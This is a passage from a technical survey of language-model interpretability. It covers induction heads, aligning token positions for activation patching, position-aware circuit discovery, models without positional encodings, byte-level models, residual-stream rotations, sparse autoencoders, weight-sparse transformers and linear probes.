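The definition that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues use is also about positions. They feed the model a block of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of ordinary language is no help. They then check that the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time, and that it makes that token more likely to come next. If the block has n tokens, the head at position i should attend to position i − n + 1. With n = 3, position 5 attends to position 3. This makes a diagonal stripe in a table of attention weights,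 which is easy to spot as long as the rows and columns are in order.

The circuit also depends on the architecture. Ordinary transformers with one layer can't form it, because the second step needs the result of the first. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues changed the keys, the vectors that a head searches through, so that each one blends in the key before it:

new kⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where the model learns s, a number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models got much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which they had barely done before. The architecture now did the job of the previous-token head, so an inspector who expected to find such a head might search in vain.

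Induction heads matter in larger models too. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small number of them in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, and performance on abstract pattern recognition fell by up to about 32%, close to the level of random guessing. It is less certain that induction heads account for most of what large models learn from context, since Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had only correlational evidence for that.

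### Lining up two sentences

Activation patching needs position numbers for a different reason, since it moves activations between runs. Consider this sentence, which a model should complete with "Mary":

```
1     2     3    4     5     6   7    8      9  10    11    12  13     14
When  Mary  and  John  went  to  the  store  ,  John  gave  a   drink  to
```

To make a comparison sentence, we replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of the model. We first run it on the original sentence and save its activations. We then run it on the comparison sentence. Finally, we run it on the comparison sentence again, but overwrite one activation with the one saved from the first run.

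The usual measure is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Suppose this is 3.5 for the original sentence, −3.5 for the altered one and 1.4 after patching. The share of the original behaviour that the patch restores is

(1.4 − (−3.5)) / (3.5 − (−3.5)) = 4.9 / 7 = 0.7

Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the relevant information is. We can predict parts of the map. Tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so positions 1 to 9 have identical activations in both runs and patching them does nothing. Before the first layer, patching position 10 fully restores the output, because the sentences differ only there. After the last layer, only position 14 matters, because the model makes its prediction from it. In between, the information moves from position 10 to position 14, and patching can show in which layers.

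Copying activations from the original run into the altered one finds those that are enough to restore the behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying in the other direction finds those that are necessary for it.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used a more selective form of patching to trace how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes such sentences. In our example, some heads at position 10 attend to position 4 and record that "John" has already appeared. Heads at position 14 use this information to reduce later heads' attention to "John". The later heads attend instead to "Mary" at position 2 and copy it to the output. Induction heads help to detect the repeated name, using a copy of "John" that a previous-token head wrote at position 5.

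The circuit has 26 heads, 18% of the total, but each has its role only at particular positions. Including those positions makes the description far more specific, because the circuit then covers only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position.

Now add the word "big" before "store" in the altered sentence. Positions 1 to 7 stay as they were, and the rest of the sentence becomes:

```
8    9      10  11    12    13  14     15
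big  store  ,   Mary  gave  a   drink  to
```

Copying position 10 from the original now puts the activation for "John" on a comma. Copying position 14 overwrites "drink", while the model makes its prediction at position 15. The program still runs, but the number it produces no longer measures the same thing.

Shifting everything after "the" by one place fixes most of this, but it may not fix all of it. GPT-2 adds a position vector to every token, so an activation copied from position 10 to position 11 can still carry information about position 10. The heads that detect the repeated name also encode the position of the earlier "John". If the extra word came before that "John", the copied signal could point to the wrong token.

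Researchers usually avoid the problem by controlling which sentences they compare. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and used only names that are single tokens. When they replaced activations with averages, they computed the averages separately for each template, because position 7 might be a verb in one and a noun in another. Zhang and Nanda replaced words only with words that have the same number of tokens. Adding random noise to a word's vector also keeps the length the same, but they found that it identified different attention heads than word replacement did, perhaps because noise puts the model into abnormal states.

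These habits have lasted. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same name-completion task, partly because it has single-token answers and controlled templates. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps the parts of its prompts in a fixed order so that they line up across prompts.

Alignment can also limit what researchers study. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied how models still found the right answer after prompts were damaged by deleting words, replacing words, scrambling spelling or inserting irrelevant sentences. In the five pretrained language models, the researchers could patch only the prompts with replaced or misspelled words, because the others no longer lined up with the originals. They therefore couldn't use patching to study deletion, which particularly needed explaining because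 it was one of the two most harmful kinds of damage. Their linear probe covered all four kinds, since a probe doesn't need two aligned runs. It predicted from an early activation whether the model would fail, with an average score of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Garg and Beck also found that the word at a position predicts the vector there less well in deeper layers. In a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, patching a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of patching an undamaged one. A few layers later, the undamaged positions mattered more, and by the late layers nearly all the effect came from patching the position where the model makes its prediction.

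### Circuits that keep track of position

Wang and colleagues found their circuit largely by hand. Automatic methods score every edge, meaning every connection from one part of the model to another, by how much patching it would change the output. Patching each edge separately is slow, so they estimate the effect with a gradient:

effect ≈ (z* − z) · ∇M

Here z is the activation at the start of the edge, z* is its value in the other run, and ∇M is how the output measure M changes with the input at the end of the edge.

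Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that these methods usually added up an edge's scores over all positions. An edge that scores 5 at the second name and −5 at the last token then totals zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge that scores only 0.5 at each of 14 positions totals 7 and ranks above an edge that scores 5 at the one position where it matters.

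They measured both errors in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. Allowing scores to cancel changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, and favouring edges with small effects at many positions changed 17.5%. Ranking the edges the same way on different samples of sentences changed only about 4%. So roughly one in six of the edges ranked as most important depended on how the method handled position.

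Their own method scores each edge separately at each position and includes the connections between positions that attention creates. This is simple if all the sentences have the same length and structure. For other sentences they use a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every example. The label "subject" covers "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the two words "Black Plague" in another example. The method adds up the scores within each span and then averages them over the examples. In our sentence about the store, "the store" and "the big store" could both be one span, so the extra word would cause no problem.

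Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write the schemas and apply them. It did better when they gave it information about which tokens most influenced the model under study. In a task about years, it first put all four digits of a year in one span, but once it had the information it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human-made schema did.

The circuits were tested on three tasks with GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Circuits that distinguish token positions matched the full model's predictions at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't, and on the task about years they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Automatically generated schemas worked about as well as human-designed ones.

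This supports the premise that current methods use structure the architecture supplies, since earlier methods either needed matching templates or lost accuracy by ignoring position. But exact position numbers aren't essential, because labelled roles can replace them. The roles must still come in the same order in every example, and a person or model must be able to read the text to assign them. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses a simpler substitute that relies on fixed headings in its prompts. If a part runs from position 20 to 30 in one prompt and from 20 to 40 in another, it matches position 25 in the first with position 30 in the second.

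### Removing the position encodings

If position numbers are so useful to inspectors, a model that doesn't receive them might seem harder to inspect. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained such models and compared them with ordinary ones. The scores are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about a missing token (lower is better). The two columns come from different tasks, so only figures in the same column are comparable:

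| Position encoding | Predicting the next token | Filling in hidden tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Fixed waves | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| Penalty for distance | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The next-token model, with 1.3 billion parameters, performed almost as well without the encodings. It still used the order of the text, since shuffling the tokens that preceded a prediction raised its average loss from about 4 to about 11. Haviv and colleagues also trained small networks to predict each token's position from the model's activations. By the middle layers, these networks were about as accurate as those trained on a model with learned position vectors.

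Haviv and colleagues suggest that the model gets position from causal attention, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, if the text begins with a special start token and one head attends equally to all the tokens it can, the start token gets a weight of 1/2 at position 2, 1/4 at position 4 and 1/100 at position 100, so the weight encodes the position. The difference in weight between neighboring positions shrinks later in the text, which fits with the finding that the estimated positions became less precise there. The models that fill in hidden tokens attend in both directions, so they lack this information, and they failed without position encodings. The same presumably holds for text diffusion models that attend in both directions.

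This trick needs at least one token that differs from the rest. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) proved that a model without encodings produces the same output at every position if all the tokens are identical. They also found that, at the start of training, such models get a much weaker push towards attending to the previous token, so the heads that induction depends on develop more slowly.

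Position encodings may matter more during training than afterwards. Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with encodings for 14,000 steps, then removed them and trained it for another 2,000. It matched a model that kept its encodings for all 16,000 steps and outperformed one that never had them. They got similar results with existing models of up to 7 billion parameters.

Some recent large models leave out encodings in part of the network. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, give the example of Kimi K3, which has no position encodings in the layers that attend to the whole text. Between these layers are others that mix information mostly from nearby tokens. In the simplest case, such a layer averages over a window of the last w tokens. With a window of 64, the averages at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64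 terms, and those at positions 32 apart share half. The similarity of two outputs that are d positions apart is then roughly

1 − d/w

and zero beyond the window. Later layers can use this similarity to tell how far apart two tokens are. An average over the whole text is much less informative. At position 1,000, it shares 99% of its terms with the average ten positions earlier.

Dawes and colleagues trained models with up to 350 million parameters and found that activations were more similar at nearby positions, and that the effect grew during training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) had already reported this similarity in models without positional encodings, but Dawes and colleagues note that its tests used only about 30 tokens.

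An inspector could easily miss this kind of position information. Earlier researchers, whom Dawes and colleagues cite, trained probes to read a token's absolute position, such as "token 57". The probes worked on models that attend to the whole text in every layer, but failed on these mixed designs. Someone who ran only that test might conclude that the model didn't represent order, even though it represented distances between tokens. Those similarities might even let an inspector put shuffled activations back in order, as correlations did for pixels.

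With language models, though, the researcher rarely needs to do that. Removing the position encodings means the model no longer receives position numbers, but the researcher still knows the order of the tokens. A design like *RePo* (2025), however, assigns new positions to tokens instead of numbering them in order. Two neighbouring words in the text may be far apart in the positions the model uses, so a researcher would have to look at both the text order and the assigned positions.

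### Words, fragments and bytes

A position number also helps less if the token there is not a whole word. In an example from Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, "The Dursleys" takes up four tokens, ending in "leys". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first fragment of a name can't contain information about later ones, except as a guess. A representation of the whole name can form only at its last fragment or later, so an inspector should look there. Research on how models recall facts, which Zhang and Nanda re-examined, likewise focuses on the last token of the subject.

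*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) found that ordinary language models given text one character at a time rebuilt representations of whole words internally. Interventions on these representations tested whether the models used them. Part of the layout that a tokenizer normally supplies can therefore reappear inside the model, but researchers then have to find where.

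Byte-level models have no tokenizer and instead read the bytes in which a computer stores text, one per letter in plain English. If tokens average four letters, a text of 100 tokens becomes 400 positions, and its attention table has 16 times as many cells. Patching is also more awkward, because the two runs stay aligned only if the swapped names have the same number of letters. Swapping "Mary" for "John" keeps them aligned, but swapping "Mary" for "Peter" shifts everything after the name by one position. The answer also takes several predictions, and the first one that distinguishes two names depends on their spelling. It is the first letter for "Mary" and "John" but the fourth for "Mary" and "Mark".

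Byte-level models seem to group bytes into larger units without a tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) tracked the attention of one such model as it copied text. The model repeatedly attended to the same few positions, which suggests that it had gathered information about the surrounding bytes there. Attention patterns alone are weak evidence of this, but those positions would be good first targets for patching.

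Other models divide the bytes into groups as they process the text. *ByteSpan* (2025) describes how the Byte Latent Transformer (2024) does this with a separate byte-level model that estimates how hard the next byte is to predict. These estimates determine the boundaries, so a new group tends to begin where the text becomes less predictable, often at the start of a word. H-Net (2025) learns where to put the boundaries while the rest of the model is trained.

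In both designs the boundaries depend on the text, so changing one word could change how the model groups the words after it. Two sentences with the same number of bytes might also have different numbers of groups. A researcher can still print the boundaries and see which letters each group contains. Schemas like those of Haklay and colleagues would also help, because they could give one label to all the bytes of a name.

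Grouping bytes into larger units may also affect what there is to find in a model. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) compared purely byte-level models with ones that combine bytes into word-sized units and later split them again. The purely byte-level models were consistently better at manipulating individual characters, mainly because of attention between bytes. Someone studying how a model with both kinds of layers handles spelling would probably do better to start with the byte-level layers than the word-level ones.

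### The order of the text and the order inside the model

Text keeps its order whatever the architecture does, so an inspector can largely follow a language model's input and output, unlike scrambled pixels. But the model itself may not be able to use that order. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) explains that a transformer with neither position encodings nor a rule about which tokens can attend to which treats every reordering of a text alike. To such a model, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are the same input. Haviv and colleagues' results suggest that it would also be a very poor language model, so this is unlikely to become a common problem.

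The objection also leaves out inspectors' need for the vectors inside the model to stay matched to the text. A standard transformer does this by giving each token its own residual stream, an architectural choice that text doesn't require. Suppose a model like the Perceiver read our sentence about Mary and John into its 512 latents. The words would still be in order, but latent 37 would not belong to any of them. Adding "big" to the sentence wouldn't shift the latents, so it would be easier to match them by number across two runs. But the researcher would have no word to suggest what latent 37 represents, and would have to work it out from what the latent responds to and what changes when they patch it.

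## Hidden units, which have no given layout

Researchers can use correlations to put scrambled pixels back in place and to work out how a robot's sensors are arranged. The same method might work on a network's hidden units, although these have no original arrangement to recover.

As with shuffled pixels, reordering a layer's units along with their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Units 12 and 13 of a fully connected layer are neighbours only in the order in which the weights are stored. Any more meaningful layout has to come from what the units do, such as which ones are active together.

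The order of the units doesn't affect the correlations between them either. A researcher could record the units' activations on many inputs and run Isomap, as Le Roux and colleagues did with pixels, and units with similar activations would end up close together. The resulting map might help people find units in the layer, but hidden units have no true grid to check it against.

### Rotating the residual stream

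A rotation is harder to undo than a reordering because it mixes the units together. Inside an MLP, it also changes the result, because the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each unit. ReLU, a common choice, sets negative values to zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get (2.83, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1). The axes of an MLP therefore matter, and they seem useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce, and they trace circuits directly in the neurons.

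No such function acts on the residual stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024) proved that rotating a transformer's stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the outputs exactly the same. For example, if the stream holds (3, 4) and a layer reads it with weights (2, 1), the layer gets 10. One rotation turns the stream into (5, 0) and the weights into (2, −1), and the layer still gets 10.

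For a whole model, let Q be the rotation, with QQᵀ = I. The new weights are

token vectors: E → EQ

weights that read from the stream: W → QᵀW

weights that write to the stream: W → WQ

and the final readout changes like any other weights that read. Each time a layer reads, Q meets Qᵀ and they cancel. Between layers the model also divides the stream by its length, but a rotation doesn't change lengths (both versions of our vector have length 5). Some models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues get around it by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

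In our example, both coordinates contributed before the rotation, but only the first did afterwards. If a researcher labelled each coordinate, the labels would apply to only one of infinitely many equivalent models.

Engineers already use this freedom. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream so that most of its variation lies in the first coordinates, then delete the last ones. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to remove outliers so that models can run on four-bit numbers. The presence of outliers suggests that training slightly favours some axes, even though the architecture doesn't.

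### What correlations cannot find

Suppose that a network represents two independent properties, s₁ and s₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that we can only observe a rotated version:

x₁ = s₁ cos θ − s₂ sin θ

x₂ = s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

The variance of x₁ is cos² θ + sin² θ = 1, and so is that of x₂. Their covariance is

cos θ sin θ · Var(s₁) − sin θ cos θ · Var(s₂) = 0

because the two variances are equal. The covariance matrix is the identity at every angle, so it contains no information about θ. The method for pixels would find a correlation of zero and an infinite distance between x₁ and x₂, whichever way we turned the axes.

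Unequal variances help identify the original axes. If s₁ had a variance of 4, the covariance at 45 degrees would be 1.5, and the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix would point along those axes. But this only works for properties at right angles to each other, and a space of n dimensions has at most n such directions. Language models probably represent far more than n features.

If the sources are Gaussian (their values follow a bell curve) and have equal variances, no statistic can find the axes. The joint density of s₁ and s₂ is then proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud of points looks the same from every angle.

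Now suppose that the sources are sparse. Each is 0 nine tenths of the time and otherwise √10 or −√10 with equal probability, so the variance is still 1. The average fourth power of x₁ is then 10 − 14 cos² θ sin² θ, while for Gaussian sources it is always 3:

| Rotation | Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Fourth power, sparse | Fourth power, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 22.5° | 0 | 8.25 | 3 |
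| 45° | 0 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 90° | 0 | 10 | 3 |

We can find the axes by rotating the data until the fourth power is as large as possible. The peak at 90 degrees is the same pair of axes with the sources swapped, so we can't tell which source is which, or which sign each should have. Independent component analysis similarly looks for axes that make the components as independent as possible. The local filters that some fully connected networks learned also depended on statistics of this kind.

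### How sparse autoencoders find directions

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector x from a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero:

z = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Dz + d

Each column of D is one direction, and each entry of z is the amount of that direction in x. Training adjusts A, D, a and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many directions at once. In the two-source example, suppose that s₁ is on at √10 = 3.16 and s₂ is off. The sum in the second term is 3.16 along the true axes and 2.24 + 2.24 = 4.47 along axes turned by 45 degrees. Both sets of axes rebuild x perfectly, so they differ only in the second term, which is lower for the true axes.

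*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers assume when they use sparse autoencoders: the network computes features, each feature is a single direction, features combine by addition, and only a few are active at once. Researchers build this last assumption into the inspection tool, whereas designers who use convolution build the assumption that nearby pixels belong together into the network itself. A sparse autoencoder works for any rotation of the residual stream because the directions it learns rotate with the stream.

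These assumptions can be wrong. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) finds that when a concept forms a curved surface in activation space, a sparse autoencoder covers it with many small, partly redundant features, which hides the overall shape.

Even when the assumptions hold, training may not find the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They set up the autoencoders using both numbers, which nobody would know for a real model. When all directions were active equally often, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, while another recovered only three. TopK allows a fixed number of active directions per input, and Korznikov and colleagues credit its success to this stricter constraint. When some directions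 were active much less often than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common directions. All four designs still explained about 71% of the variance, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, while holding some parts at or near random values. These baselines scored about as well as normal autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on matching single features to known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). However, one baseline only requires each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, so a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature.

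### Features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the model under study instead of the autoencoder. They used the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

- the trained model
- the model with all weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance
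- the same, but with the trained token vectors kept
- the model as it was before its first training step
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream and sampled 100 features from each. A larger language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether tokens marked in other examples activated the feature.

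In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest, the randomised versions did noticeably worse. This fits an earlier result that Heap and colleagues cite, in which such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. They also cite a study of chess-playing models in which autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that text differs from chess because rare things in text, such as an unusual word, tend to be meaningful in themselves.

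One possible explanation is that the sparse structure was already in the text. If an input is x = Dz with a sparse z, then multiplying it by random weights W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. A feature for the token *serendipitous* can thus survive in a random transformer that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. In a similar result with images, Adebayo and colleagues found that an untrained convolutional network still produced the outline of a bird.

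In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in randomised models they mostly responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that average interpretability scores don't measure this difference.

### Features that fire together

Once an autoencoder has provided features, the correlation trick can be tried on those. Li and colleagues took about 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and ran 50,000 documents through the model. They counted how often each pair of features was active within the same block of 256 tokens, and turned the counts into a phi coefficient:

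φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁·m₀·m·₁m·₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fired, m₀₀ the number in which neither did, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one did. The terms under the root are the total numbers of blocks in which each feature fired or did not fire. The formula gives the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables.

They used only these numbers to divide the features into groups, which they call lobes. With two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another mostly for scientific papers.

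Features in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions, even though the lobes were found without using directions. Li and colleagues tested this in two ways. Groups based on direction agreed with the lobes more than shuffled groups did, by 954 standard deviations. A simple classifier could also predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and did better than with random directions by 74 standard deviations. These results rule out chance, but they don't measure how close the match is, because with thousands of features even a loose match would be many standard deviations from chance. Li and colleagues didn't run the tests on an untrained model, so it isn't clear how much of the match comes from training.

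The resulting map is much rougher than the one for pixels, and it groups features by topic without showing what any of them does. It also doesn't flatten well into two dimensions, which are enough for a photograph's pixels, because the variance of the feature directions falls slowly from one dimension to the next. At the rate Li and colleagues measured, the hundredth dimension still has about a ninth of the variance of the first.

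### Methods that need no coordinates

In *coordinate free interpretability theory*, an essay on LessWrong, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes the stricter standard that an interpretation of a network should stay the same whatever coordinates we use for its internal states. The change of coordinates can be a rotation or any other smooth, reversible function g. The layer before applies g to its output and the layer after undoes it, so the network as a whole behaves as before.

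Wentworth argues that, near any one point, only a layer's rank survives arbitrary changes of coordinates. For example, a layer may map 512 numbers to 512 numbers while using only a 22-number summary of its input. We can detect this from the layer's derivatives in any coordinates. Across more than a single point, topology also survives, such as whether the inputs that produce a certain output form a line, a circle or a knot. Sparsity doesn't, because some choice of coordinates makes any layer sparse. Wentworth guesses that low-rank summaries would account for a bit less than half of interpretability and topology for a small part of the rest, so he looks for good reasons to prefer some coordinates over others.

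The layout could come from the data, since pixels have neighbours and words have an order. Wentworth objected that this would mean "importing our own knowledge of structure in the data", when he would rather use only what the network has learned. A reader replied that designers already import this knowledge when they choose convolution. Wentworth agreed, and hoped for a method that would rediscover such features of the architecture by itself, perhaps by ruling out coordinates that change drastically when the weights change slightly. The reader doubted that this would be easy for convolution, which has a huge number of symmetries to discover because it repeats the same filter everywhere.

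The experiments on scrambled images partly answer Wentworth's objection, because they recovered the pixel layout from the data without using any knowledge of the grid. But this helps only at the input. Another reader pointed out that the first linear layer usually scrambles whatever axes the data had, unless the architecture keeps parts of the input separate, as convolution does with areas of an image and transformers do with tokens.

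A third reader suggested using the eigenvectors of a layer's activation statistics as natural axes, and noted that these are unique only if no eigenvalues are equal. The example with two sources has the same limit. Wentworth replied that these axes also depend on allowing no coordinate changes other than rotations.

His standard may be stricter than inspectors need. A transformer reads its stream by matrix multiplication, so an arbitrary curved change of coordinates would turn it into a different kind of network. Another comment makes a similar point about ReLU networks. If the result must still be a ReLU network, the only coordinate changes allowed are generally reordering and rescaling the units, although trained networks may be close to exceptional cases that allow more.

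### Structure added on purpose

Designers could also give hidden units a layout from the start. Margalit, Lee and colleagues, in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, did this to model the visual cortex, where neighbouring neurons tend to respond to similar things. They took ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and gave every unit a fixed position on a flat sheet, one sheet per layer. Training then minimised

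task loss + 0.25 × (spatial loss, summed over layers)

where the spatial loss is low if nearby units have more similar responses than distant ones. Le Roux and colleagues looked for positions that fit the correlations, whereas this training changes the correlations to fit the positions.

The sheets came to resemble brain maps. In an early layer, the edge angle that units preferred changed smoothly across the sheet, and a later layer had patches for categories such as faces and places. A linear readout identified the object in 43.9% of photographs, compared with 48.5% for the same network without the spatial loss.

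Someone who knew what one unit on such a sheet responded to could make a good guess about its neighbours. But it may be less clear what each individual unit responds to. In the early layer, 20–31% of units were strongly selective for edge angle, compared with 35–50% without the spatial loss. Margalit and colleagues were studying brains, and didn't test whether people found the network easier to understand.

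In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict connections instead of positions. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was left. This sparsity also gives the residual stream meaningful axes, because rotating the model would fill in zeros that the training rule requires. For example, the rotation that turned (3, 4) into (5, 0) would turn a pair of weights (2, 0) into (1.2, −1.6).

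Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of each model, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks, replacing everything else with its average activation. At equal overall performance, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

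Another circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text to estimate how deeply lists are nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Very long lists did cause this error, including in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that these models will never reach the frontier. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still called it a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

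The pruning method Gao and colleagues use to extract circuits can also find circuits that misrepresent the model. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the work on simple English stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and one about a girl with "when". This circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she". Some nodes also had a different role in the pruned circuit than in the full model. Drori replaced deleted activations with zero rather than their average, which may have made these problems worse. Drori concludes that the pruning is at fault, and not necessarily sparse training. One commenter suggested a stricter test, in which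 an adversary chooses which deleted nodes to switch back on.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without pruning the model. They delete one weight, collect the places in a text where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. It must also work on new text. In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights had such a rule. The fairest comparison is between two models by Drori with the same architecture, where the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short rule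 that passes.

Since ordinary models need much less compute to run, Gao and colleagues also tried using a sparse model to inspect an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with linear maps that translate activations between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change over to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. For large models, they suggest training a sparse partner on a narrow but important set of tasks, such as those involving deception.

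## Linear readouts and other sequence architectures

Saurez and colleagues attribute the success of linear probes to the linear readouts in a transformer's design. If they are right, probes may fail on a model without such readouts. Probes are more likely to work on a new architecture if training produces readable directions by itself.

### The theorem and its proof

The argument concerns two places where a transformer reads linearly. The output layer does so to predict the next token, and an attention head does so when it multiplies information from another position by a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream.

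Saurez and colleagues call a feature "communicable" if different contexts can share its value and a linear step can recover that value:

φᵀW h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context c

Here h(c) is the activation vector in context c, W is the matrix of the linear step, and φ is a list of weights for that step's outputs. The feature's value is f(c), and g turns it into a number.

According to the theorem, all contexts that express such a feature hold the relevant information in the same subspace, which depends on the feature and the model's weights but not on the context. The proof is short. Multiplying φᵀ by W gives a fixed list of weights, w, so the linear step computes w · h(c). If two contexts have the same value, then

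w · h(c₁) = w · h(c₂), so w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

and their vectors can differ only in directions that don't affect the result. For example, let w be (2, 1), and suppose that "Paris" produces the vector (4, 2) and "the city with the Eiffel Tower" produces (3, 4). Both give 10. The vectors differ by (1, −2), which contributes 2 − 2 = 0. A probe with the weights (2, 1) therefore reads the same value from both texts.

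Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word's vector points along the direction for its meaning. In Llama 3 8B, they compared the vectors of class names with those of texts that belong to a class without naming it. In 86–98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset, the names were closer to texts from their own class. With only the name vectors as directions, the best head sorted 83% of texts about countries into the right one of five classes. That figure is somewhat inflated because the head was the best of about a thousand. The results fit the theorem, but any theory in which models store meanings as directions would also predict them.

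### What the definition assumes

The theorem covers only features that a linear step can already read, so its conclusion that they have a form a linear probe can read follows mostly from how it defines them. It remains open whether the features that inspectors care about meet that definition.

Suppose that two numbers in the stream are each 0 or 1, and that the feature is "exactly one of them is 1". No weighted sum can separate (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), because both pairs add up to (1, 1) and so have the same total score. But an MLP in the next layer can compute the feature as

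ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

which is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. The model could rely on this feature even though no linear probe would find it.

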